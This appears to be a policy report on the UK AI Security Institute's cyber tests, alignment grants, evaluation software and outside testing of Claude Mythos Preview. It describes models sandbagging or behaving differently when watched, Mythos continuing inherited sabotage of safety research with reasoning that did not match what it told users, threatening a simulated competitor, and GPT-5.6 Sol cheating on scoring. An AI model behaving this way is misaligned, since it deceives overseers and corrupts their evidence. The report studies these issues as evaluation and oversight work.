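| | Zero Energy | Debate research |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can these models take over a well-protected simulated network on their own? | Can training make a model honest about things people cannot check? |
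| Time scale | Five months to build, then hours or days per run. Each new model needs a new test. | Probably years, with no release date to meet. |
| Need for secret access | High. Testers need versions of the models without their public safeguards. | Low for the mathematics. Many experiments can use public models. |
| Output | Success rates, times and costs for named models. | Proofs, safety cases and a list of unsolved problems. |
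| Who can use it | The developer, the NCSC and anyone who defends a network. | Any developer or researcher, once the method works. |

The different time scales make it harder in practice to run both kinds of work. A government can see within weeks whether a test was useful, while the debate research may produce nothing a developer can use for years, or may fail. But Zero Energy is already less useful for comparing the strongest models, because both Astra models solved every completed run and now differ only in time and cost. A proof about debate would still hold after OpenAI released another model.

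Some of AISI's research on solutions is more concrete. Its Control team has built ControlArena, a set of simulated workplaces that resemble AI developers' computer systems. Researchers use it to check whether measures such as monitoring by a second AI would catch a model that was secretly doing damage. This work needs realistic details about how developers operate, and it looks much more like testing than the debate research does.

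### How testing and research help each other

When AISI's testers find a way around a safeguard, researchers can study that failure and try to prevent it. AISI helped test early versions of Constitutional Classifiers, a defence developed by Anthropic. It has also studied how attackers can misuse services that let customers train a company's model further, and found basic limits on how well developers can defend these services.

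AISI's research also produces new tests. Its researchers created AgentHarm to measure whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks. They found that leading models often carried out malicious requests even without a jailbreak, and that models kept their skills after simple jailbreaks. AISI now uses AgentHarm, including tasks it has kept private, to test safeguards before a model's release.

Research may help testers most when it shows them which results to trust. A model might "sandbag", or deliberately hide what it can do. AISI's Autonomous Systems team is studying three ways this could happen. A model might underperform when it detects a test, misbehave only when it has evidence that the date is later than any pre-release test, or misbehave so rarely that testers are unlikely to see it.

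A short series of test runs would almost always miss rare misbehaviour. If a model did something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, twelve runs would have only about a 1.2% chance of revealing it. Testers need either far more runs or a method that does not depend on the behaviour appearing. AISI is trying out several such methods, including detecting lies from a model's answers and using "probes" to look for signs of deception in its internal activity.

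Sandbagging matters much more for failed tests than for successful ones. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, so it is clearly able to. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it did not solve the range under AISI's conditions. There is no sign that it was holding back, but only research into sandbagging could make a failure firm evidence of inability.

Testing and this kind of research therefore complement each other. Testing is less closely linked to research on debate, because a proof about honest training would do little to improve next month's cyber test, and Zero Energy's results do not help anyone refute an unanswerable argument.

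### The letter of 29 November 2026

Two days before AISI published the Zero Energy results, its directors warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI might soon improve faster than people could oversee and control it. They stressed that they were highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The institute published the letter on 30 November at Burnham's request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

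On safety research, the directors wrote that current techniques had "significant limitations" and that they saw "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This means the techniques are unproven on much stronger models, not that they will certainly fail. Debate is one example, because AISI's own argument for it is unfinished.

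Much of the letter was about AI companies using AI to build their next models. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. The average OpenAI researcher was managing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

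Even partial automation worried the directors. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This is a practical case of the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve.

Inc. Russia reported that many of the figures came from the developers' own estimates, and that shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress. AISI has measured cyber skills independently. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had found the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. These measurements support the claim that AI's abilities are growing quickly, but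 they cannot confirm how much research the companies have automated.

The letter also described a weakness in testing models just before release. Companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had already written in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks were appearing earlier, during development. It planned to draft voluntary standards on monitoring, openness about automated research, and risk management, and said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

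### Should a government institute test more or research more?

One argument for concentrating on tests is that AISI has access to unreleased models and to advice from the security services, which few universities or non-profits could match. Ministers and the NCSC can use the results immediately. Zero Energy also showed how much work it takes to keep up with new models, since a test that took five months to build failed to separate the two strongest models on its first use. AISI has roughly 100 staff, so moving people to long-term research could leave it without a hard enough test when the next model arrives.

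Other organisations can also do much of the fundamental research, including the mathematics of debate, and AISI can fund it through grants. An institute that designs safety methods may find it harder to judge them impartially. If a developer adopted a form of debate that AISI had invented, the institute would be assessing its own work. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as Prime Minister, told the New York Times that companies could not be left to "mark their own homework", and the same concern would apply to the government.

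Better tests make a model safer only if someone knows how to fix the problems they reveal. AISI expects existing control methods to become unreliable above some level of AI ability, because human checkers will no longer be able to keep up. If that happens, a government with excellent tests but no alignment research could identify problems that it had no way to fix. Developers do their own safety research, but they also have products to sell. Public researchers can pursue methods that may take years, and can keep working if a company refuses to share a model.

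AISI's rule is to favour solutions that a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver. By that rule, the strongest candidates for more in-house research are sandbagging, control and ways of bringing out a model's full ability, because all three benefit from close access to models and directly improve the tests. The case for researching the theory of debate inside government is weaker, but a small team is still worth having to decide which outside projects to fund and to recognise when a proof rests on an assumption that real models do not meet.

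The extra £120 million should allow AISI to expand both testing and research. But unless it publishes how it divides the money, outsiders will struggle to tell whether its work on solutions is catching up with its work on risks.

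## Grants and tools that the UK institute gives to outside researchers

AISI has too few staff to do all the safety research it wants done, so it also pays outside researchers to do some of it. It has run grant schemes since October 2024, and it gives away the software it built for running evaluations.

AISI's first grant scheme offered up to £200,000 for work on "systemic" risks, such as AI failures that disrupt financial markets, healthcare or energy grids, and funded 20 projects. In March 2025 AISI opened a Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on problems such as cyber attacks and misuse, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025 and offers up to £1 million per project. It is a good test of what happens when a national institute pays for independent fundamental research.

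### Who pays for the Alignment Project

AISI leads the Alignment Project, but much of the money comes from other governments, companies and philanthropists. The project started with just over £15 million, and its first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and ARIA, the UK's agency for high-risk research. In February 2026, new contributions of £12 million brought the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The backers that joined then included Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

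Partners can spend their money separately rather than pay into a shared fund. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR committed $1 million, which pays for four Canadian projects at up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). At the maximum rate, the money would last about 18 months.

Accounts differ on whether £27 million is the size of the fund or the amount already awarded. In February 2026 AISI described it as the total available, and the government did the same in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But AISI later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it had awarded more than £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round alone, which would average about £450,000 per project.

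An earlier estimate suggests that the grants were smaller. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, posted that about 100 applications were very promising and that funding them would take £13–17 million more than the project had. If he was counting from the original £15 million, the average application needed about £300,000, and 60 grants of that size would total around £18 million. The February description is therefore safer to use, although AISI may have committed the rest of the money afterwards.

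### What a grantee gets and how AISI chooses

A successful applicant can receive cash for salaries and other costs, cloud computing credits, and regular advice from an expert researcher. Some of the backers are investors, so a company may receive venture capital in return for a stake.

Applicants first sent in a short proposal. AISI researchers, called "research sponsors", judged it on the five criteria in UK AISI's *How to apply*: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101.

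Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for about four weeks to improve the research plan and budget. A panel assessed the final proposals. AISI kept sponsors off the panel because they might favour proposals they had helped to write. Sixty projects in eight countries won funding, which is about one in 13 of the applications but three in five of those shortlisted.

The grant periods are short for fundamental research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects AISI paid for directly and six to 24 months for others. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones. A university can usually wait for the money, but a small non-profit might struggle to pay salaries in the meantime. AISI may make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

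Projects had to address one of two questions in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The first, the problem of AI control, is how people can stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to. The second, which is closer to alignment, is how they can design a system that does not try. AISI invited answers from many disciplines, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* also lists game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

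### Three of the funded projects

LawZero won a grant for work on Scientist AI, a system it is building to reason about the world without acting on its own. One part of the work tracks the source and trustworthiness of web text, which should help the model separate fact from opinion and make it less likely to copy bad behaviour from human conversations. Another part uses one component to propose hypotheses and another to check them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little drive to pursue goals ("agency") as possible.

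An evaluation team could measure how often a finished model deceives its users, but LawZero needs control over how a model learns because it is trying to design one with less reason to deceive.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour. For example, a well-designed auction can give every bidder an incentive to bid honestly. Their team is modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs result.

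The economists are also studying what an AI system should remember. A developer can build an AI negotiator that forgets a client's secret on request, which a human negotiator can't do. Testers can check whether a particular agent misuses a secret, while the economists are looking for rules that would give any agent less opportunity or incentive to do so.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a larger scale and examine whether developers could use it to steer training away from simpler, misaligned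 solutions.

If the method works, it might also help evaluators, who now have to test each new model afresh.

### What happened to the second round

In February 2026, AISI and the government said a second round would open that summer. AISI later updated the project's website, stating that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason for the change, but expected to offer other academic grants.

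If AISI had already awarded all £27 million, a shortage of money might explain it. The project may also have lost staff. Irving and other researchers from AISI's Alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, helped found Resolution, an alignment research organisation that aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. No published account links their move to the second round, but any team would struggle to select and advise dozens of projects while losing senior staff.

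The delay matters because the grants are short. A researcher who left another subject to work on alignment for a year may return to that subject if there is no further money. An applicant who narrowly missed funding in the first round also has to look for it elsewhere.

### Does the money add research or replace other funding?

A grant adds research if it pays for work that would not otherwise have happened. If another funder would have paid for the same project, the grant mainly saves that funder money, which the funder may then spend on something else useful.

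In its grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI tried to bring in new people by inviting applications from researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". Bergemann and Morris fit that aim because they are bringing established ideas from economics to AI safety. AISI did not say in its announcement how many of the 60 teams were new to the subject, so it is hard to tell how typical these two are.

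LawZero is a weaker example. It was already set up to build Scientist AI and has several large philanthropic backers, so it would probably have continued without AISI. The grant may have let it do more or work faster, but it didn't create a new line of research.

AISI could have asked Alignment Project applicants directly whether their research would happen without a grant. It asks Challenge Fund applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", but the Alignment Project's five criteria include no such test. Applicants can also have other funding for the same project as long as they declare it.

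The number of strong applications suggests that there was more good work than money in 2025. Irving's estimated gap of £13–17 million was slightly larger than the £12 million that new backers later contributed. The Alignment Project's first £15 million, worth about $20 million, was also more than the biggest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, published by Transformer, which Open Philanthropy mainly funds, put that spending at about $12 million. Other funders would therefore probably not have paid for most of the 60 projects at that time.

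Much more private money was available by late 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has awarded Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The full grant is more than four times the size of the entire Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving has also given Redwood $36 million. A strong alignment proposal probably has a better chance of private funding now than when AISI began.

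But this private funding may not be reliable. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next large increase depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. If those sales disappoint, many safety organisations could run short of money at once. A government fund would then be a valuable backup, unless ministers had already cut it for other reasons.

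Other funders already cover related subjects. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the mathematical work on AI safety that ARIA pays for through its Safeguarded AI programme, including formal verification, which aims to prove that a system meets its specification. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023, has more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several grants for evaluations of cyber attacks and other large-scale harms.

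The overlap with ARIA looks larger, since ARIA and AISI both use public money to support mathematical safety research. But some overlap is worth paying for while nobody knows which approach will work. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, which should help the two avoid accidentally funding the same proposal twice.

### Does the money influence what researchers study or say?

AISI said it would consider good ideas outside its list of priorities, but researchers who need money have an obvious reason to choose a subject on the list. AISI also suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists of open problems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood. That could help newcomers find a useful question, but it could also lead many of them to the same few questions and leave others unexamined.

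The month of work with a sponsor has a similar effect. It probably improves proposals, but it also lets AISI steer each one towards its own view of the problem. Keeping the sponsor off the final panel protects against favouritism but does not undo this steering.

The grant terms leave researchers fairly free. Researchers own what they produce, although the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence to use it. They can't spend the grant on lobbying, but they can lobby with other money. AISI said it would decide on any limits to publication case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project. This is the most worrying term, because researchers may not know at the start whether they will be able to publish an awkward result.

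None of this bans criticism of the government, but a small organisation that depends on monthly payments from a government department and hopes for another grant may decide that publicly attacking AISI is not worth the risk. Such self-censorship is hard to detect because it leaves no record. Researchers at a university with many sources of income have less to fear.

The companies' contributions raise the same concern. OpenAI said that its money would not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects, but AISI's rules allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI joined after AISI's planned deadline for deciding the first round, so it would have had more opportunity to influence a second round.

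The project's advisers include people who work for organisations in the field, such as Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, and Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood. UK AISI says its advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, and it told applicants it considered conflicts of interest from the first stage. There is no evidence that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. Advisers who know such a small field well will often know the applicants too, so AISI would benefit from publishing which advisers stepped aside from which decisions.

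### Should AISI be a research funder?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (November 2026) that AISI should not become a research funder. They consider its technical staff its most important asset and think it should use them only where it "can add unique value". On large research programmes, they want AISI to work with ARIA, help set priorities and lend its experts.

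The first round of the Alignment Project shows why staff time is a concern. Irving and his team reviewed more than 800 applications. At half an hour each, that would take more than 400 hours, or over ten weeks of full-time work for one person. AISI then had to provide sponsors for 101 shortlisted applicants and regular advice to 60 projects. The same researchers could have spent that time on AISI's own research into control or sandbagging.

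Few bodies other than AISI can offer money, computing power and expert advice together. A mathematician new to alignment may need experts to tell her which assumptions are unrealistic for current models, but their advice is of little use if she lacks the money and computing power to run experiments. AISI's researchers also learn about promising work early and can use it to improve their tests.

This reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Resolution has several of the same experts and far more money, and it plans to spend a small part of its grant on outside alignment research. AISI still has closer links to government and more experience testing unreleased models, but these advantages matter less for a project on the mathematics of training than for one on models' hidden abilities.

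Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal would keep much of the benefit. ARIA could hold the money and manage the contracts while AISI helped to choose the projects. Part of the Alignment Project already works similarly, with the charity Renaissance Philanthropy administering OpenAI's grant. But this arrangement mainly saves administrators' time. AISI's experts would still have to read proposals and advise researchers, so AISI would save their time only by supporting fewer projects. It could reasonably concentrate on projects that need knowledge of its tests and leave the rest to other funders.

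### Inspect, the shared testing software

AISI also supports outside researchers with Inspect, its software for running evaluations. It made Inspect open source in April 2024, so anyone can use, examine and adapt the code.

To find out how many of 100 hacking tasks a model can solve, a tester needs software that gives the model each task, lets it use tools such as a web browser, continues the exchange over many steps and scores the result. UK AISI says Inspect has functions for writing instructions to a model, giving it tools, holding long exchanges with it and using a second model to grade its answers. Because these parts work in a standard way, one organisation can run another's test without rebuilding it.

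In November 2024 AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. Two organisations that use Inspect may ask a model completely different questions, but if they take the same test from Inspect Evals, they are likely to share the questions and the scoring.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. They do not name these users, so readers cannot tell which testers of a particular model depend on the same software. They want Inspect to become the standard tool for public bodies, non-profits, companies and AI developers, and expect this to cut costs significantly for new firms. They also expect it to give British firms an advantage, because those firms could recruit people who already know the software and could work with the team that maintains it.

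Inspect saves a new evaluator the months it might otherwise spend writing and checking basic software. It helps much less with the most difficult kinds of testing, because the evaluator still has to find experts, gain access to models and design good tests. No evaluator could have designed the Zero Energy network with general testing software alone, for example.

### How a shared tool could mislead everyone

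If most evaluators use Inspect, a flaw in it could lead them all to make the same mistake. For example, a bug in Inspect that cut off a model's access to a tool after a certain number of steps would make them all underestimate what the model can do on long tasks.

Testers often copy an example or leave the standard settings unchanged, and these shared habits could do as much harm as a programming error. If the usual instructions to a grading model make it too generous, several teams could wrongly report that a safeguard works. A model might also learn to recognise the usual test format and behave better whenever it sees it. These are hypothetical examples of how Inspect could mislead its users, not reports of faults in it.

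Open-source software has some protection against errors because every organisation that uses it can look for them and share fixes. Four private tools might each contain a different fault, with only one team to find it. But people are less likely to question a standard setting that appears to work, and publishing the code does little to stop a model from recognising a familiar test.

Evaluators could keep most of the savings and still check for these problems. One of them could maintain separate software and use it to repeat a sample of important tests, with its own instructions and scoring method. If the results differed, the evaluators would know that at least one of the tools or methods was affecting the score.

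## One model, several testers: Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 at least six outside groups examined Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, mostly with their own tests. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners for defensive security work, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Few outsiders could try the model, so most of what the public knew about it came from Anthropic and these testers.

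### Who tested the model

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), a long account of the model's abilities and risks, on the day of the announcement. The company reports that it gave the model to various outside groups, including government organisations. These groups tested it for cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

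Anthropic named only some of the testers. METR and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, tested the model before release, and Anthropic used their findings to judge whether the model could automate AI research. Andon Labs had it run a simulated business. Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist assessed the model's "welfare", which concerns whether it has experiences or interests that matter morally.

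Three other sets of results in the system card, on cyber attacks, AI research and sabotage of safety research, came from testers that Anthropic did not name. AISI later published the same sabotage figures under its own name. The cyber results probably came from AISI too, because Anthropic and AISI both reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network but failed on an industrial one.

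Anthropic also used outside help in its own biology tests. More than a dozen experts questioned the model, and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics graded the model's work on a design task that 57 people had also attempted. Dyno had been giving people this task since 2018 and held the model to the same standard. But Anthropic ran both the experts' exercise and the model's attempts at Dyno's task, so this work was less independent than the other outside tests.

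The testers did not all receive the same version of Mythos Preview. Andon Labs had only an earlier one, which Anthropic said it regretted. Two testers may disagree about the model because they tested different versions.

### AISI's test on The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulated company network in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI built the network because its shorter hacking puzzles tested only one skill at a time. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

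In April, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial site. It got stuck on the site's ordinary computer systems, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Performance was still improving at that limit, so a higher cap would probably have produced better results. But the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

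AISI then received a newer version of the model. That version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement, because each version had only ten attempts. If the two versions were equally able, the newer one would still get six or more of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The first successes on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that its estimate of AI capabilities can change with a later version of the same model, even without a new release.

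### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its software, machine-learning and cyber security tasks, and records how long the successful ones take. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write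 the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If k were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person four hours or less. The 50% horizon therefore describes tasks on which the model is still unreliable.

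METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, because only 5 of the 228 take a person that long. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. It had very few, so one faulty task, or one that happened to suit the model, could have changed the estimate considerably.

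The interval includes 11 hours, roughly Claude Opus 4.6's result, so this result alone does not show that Mythos Preview was better at METR's tasks. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April, had predicted this problem.

METR had already tried to deal with the shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The larger collection was too easy for the strongest model within four months.

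### How the testers used each other's work

AISI calculates time horizons too, but only for cyber tasks and at an 80% success rate. In February it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. To check this against other evidence, AISI fitted its own trend to METR's results for software tasks and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

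A third group, Lyptus Research, applied METR's method to cyber attacks with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The groups agree that progress is fast but differ on the exact rate. A doubling time of 4.2 months means roughly a sevenfold increase over a year, and one of 5.7 months roughly a fourfold increase.

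This agreement is useful because the groups used different tasks. But they all measured progress by how long tasks take people, so a weakness in that approach could mislead all of them. For example, METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

AISI and METR also ran out of hard tasks at the same time. AISI had only six cyber tasks lasting eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Both bodies could tell that the model exceeded what their tasks could measure, but not by how much. A second tester did not help here because it also lacked harder tasks.

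Epoch AI depends on METR more directly, since its *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures from METR's analysis. It makes them easier to compare with other measures, but a number that appears on both sites is still a single measurement.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. It found that its models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. Anthropic attributed this to advances by its human researchers, not to help from AI. It said it could not publish the details because the research was sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more detail. Outside testers can therefore check some claims that the public can't, although readers still have to trust the testers' judgement.

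### Why the scoring rule matters

In June, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. An agent cheats when it passes a task without doing it as intended, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. R&D World reported that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had previously evaluated. The estimates below come from METR (2026).

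| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative.

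The choice of rule also changes how the models rank. GPT-5.6 Sol looks weaker than Mythos Preview if its result is 11.3 hours, and much stronger if it is 71 or 270 hours. A government that saw only one of these numbers could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

METR calculated all three figures itself, so a single organisation can discover that a scoring rule matters. But a second organisation may have tasks without the same loopholes, and may disagree about what counts as cheating. AISI later provided a different kind of evidence when GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of AISI's Zero Energy test.

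A second tester may also publish under different conditions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved the text of its report. METR still published the awkward result, but a developer would find it harder to suppress such a result if another body had also reached it.

### The tests of Mythos Preview compared

| Tester | Question | Method | Access | Result | Publication |
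|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber | Can it complete a network attack alone? | Simulated networks | Pre-release version, then a newer one | The Last Ones: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 | Own posts, April and May |
| AISI, sabotage | Would it undermine safety research? | 297 simulated research scenarios | Two unreleased versions and their written reasoning | No unprompted sabotage; continued existing sabotage 7% of the time | Own post and report, April |
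| METR | How long a task can it complete? | Tasks timed with people | Early version | At least 16 hours | Own chart, May |
| Epoch AI | How capable is it at AI research? | Not described in the system card | Pre-release | No separate figure | Mention in the system card |
| Unnamed tester | Can it make research discoveries? | One unpublished machine-learning task | Early version, limited time | Found 4 of 5 key insights | Summary in the system card |
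| Andon Labs | How does it treat competitors? | Simulated vending business | Earlier version | More aggressive than two previous Claude models | Summary in the system card |
| Eleos AI Research and a psychiatrist | Are there signs of distress or other welfare concerns? | Independent assessments | Before the announcement | Broadly supported Anthropic's findings | Summaries in the system card; Eleos also wrote a report |

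### What would be unknown without each tester

Without AISI's cyber tests, the public would not know how reliably Mythos Preview could complete a long attack. Anthropic reported that the model had solved a company network simulation, but not how many attempts it had needed. AISI reported that the model succeeded three times in ten, which is much less dependable than "solved" suggests. Nobody outside Anthropic and AISI would have known about the improvement in May either. Anthropic's older tests could not have provided this information, because the model had already solved every challenge Anthropic ran from one standard set.

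AISI's sabotage tests revealed a weakness that Anthropic's generally positive assessment might otherwise have missed. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that Mythos Preview never sabotaged safety research unprompted. But when given a task in which another model had already begun the sabotage, it actively continued 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 65% of those cases, its reasoning did not match what it told the user, compared with 5–8% for the two older models.

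Anthropic said it was disappointed by this result, although it considered the weakness fairly narrow. It is also unclear how often a model would inherit another model's sabotage in real use.

The absence of unprompted sabotage is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the tests. When asked to tell real work from AISI's imitation of it, Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that four older models did little better than chance in a similar comparison. A second tester would add little if its scenarios were just as easy to recognise.

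METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was less useful than its long series of measurements. The estimate of "at least 16 hours" confirmed that the model was very capable but could not clearly separate it from its predecessor. Without the series, AISI would have had no similar trend in general software work to compare with its own, and Lyptus would have had to invent a method. Anthropic also continued to use METR as a tester, and in September it cited METR's findings to support its view that Claude Fable 5.1 posed a low risk of speeding up AI research.

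The unnamed research tester overlapped with METR but studied a different kind of task. It estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the insights that Mythos Preview rediscovered. The model also drew overconfident conclusions and did not test its ideas thoroughly, which a single time-horizon figure would not show. Because the tester is anonymous, readers cannot check who did the work or what ties they had to Anthropic.

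Without Andon Labs, there would have been a gap in the evidence about how the model competes. In Andon's simulation, Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to control the competitor's prices. Andon had told the models that only the most profitable would survive, so Mythos Preview was acting under strong pressure. Anthropic had done little testing of long competitions between AI agents and called Andon's work a valuable primary source.

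The welfare assessors' work was closer to a second check on Anthropic's own. According to *Overview*, a summary of the system card, Eleos supported Anthropic's findings, and the psychiatrist held about 20 hours of sessions with the model. A second opinion is still useful because there is no agreed method for assessing model welfare. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of Eleos's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

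Epoch AI's pre-release test is the hardest to justify from public evidence, because the system card does not separate Epoch's findings from METR's. The test may have influenced Anthropic privately. Epoch contributed more visibly in June, when it gathered the public evidence on the model's cyber abilities to examine claims that Anthropic had exaggerated them.

Judged by the five questions about overlap, AISI and METR complemented each other because they had different tasks and asked partly different questions. They were weakest on access, because every pre-release test of Mythos Preview depended on Anthropic's permission, and having more testers would not have helped if Anthropic had refused.

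### Should each tester build its own replacement tests?

Mythos Preview made many existing tests obsolete, and several organisations were soon working on harder ones. METR needed longer tasks, and AISI needed better-defended networks. Epoch AI released MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks, some of which it believes would take an engineer weeks. Anthropic also needed new tests, because the model exceeded the top human performance thresholds on all its automated research tasks. A critic could reasonably ask why each organisation should pay for its own new tests when the next model may make them obsolete within months.

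The cost rises with the length of the tasks, because someone has to pay experts to do them. If a tester wants 30 tasks that take a person 40 hours each, and asks three experts to complete every one, the experts will need 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person, before any AI model attempts a task. Three organisations doing this independently would need about six years of expert work, much of it from the same small group of specialists.

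This objection is strongest where the tests overlap. METR's collection already includes cyber security tasks, so METR and AISI could share some tasks and their human completion times. Both have too few long tasks, and a larger shared set would make their estimates less dependent on one or two unusual results. They would have to keep the tasks private, because a developer might otherwise train a model on them, even by accident.

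The objection is weaker for tests that measure different things. AISI's networks test whether a model can carry out an attack, while METR's tasks cover a wider range of technical work. Combining them would save some money but lose one of the measurements. Even where the two bodies shared tasks, each would still need its own scoring and some tasks that nobody else had, so that they didn't both miss the same problems.

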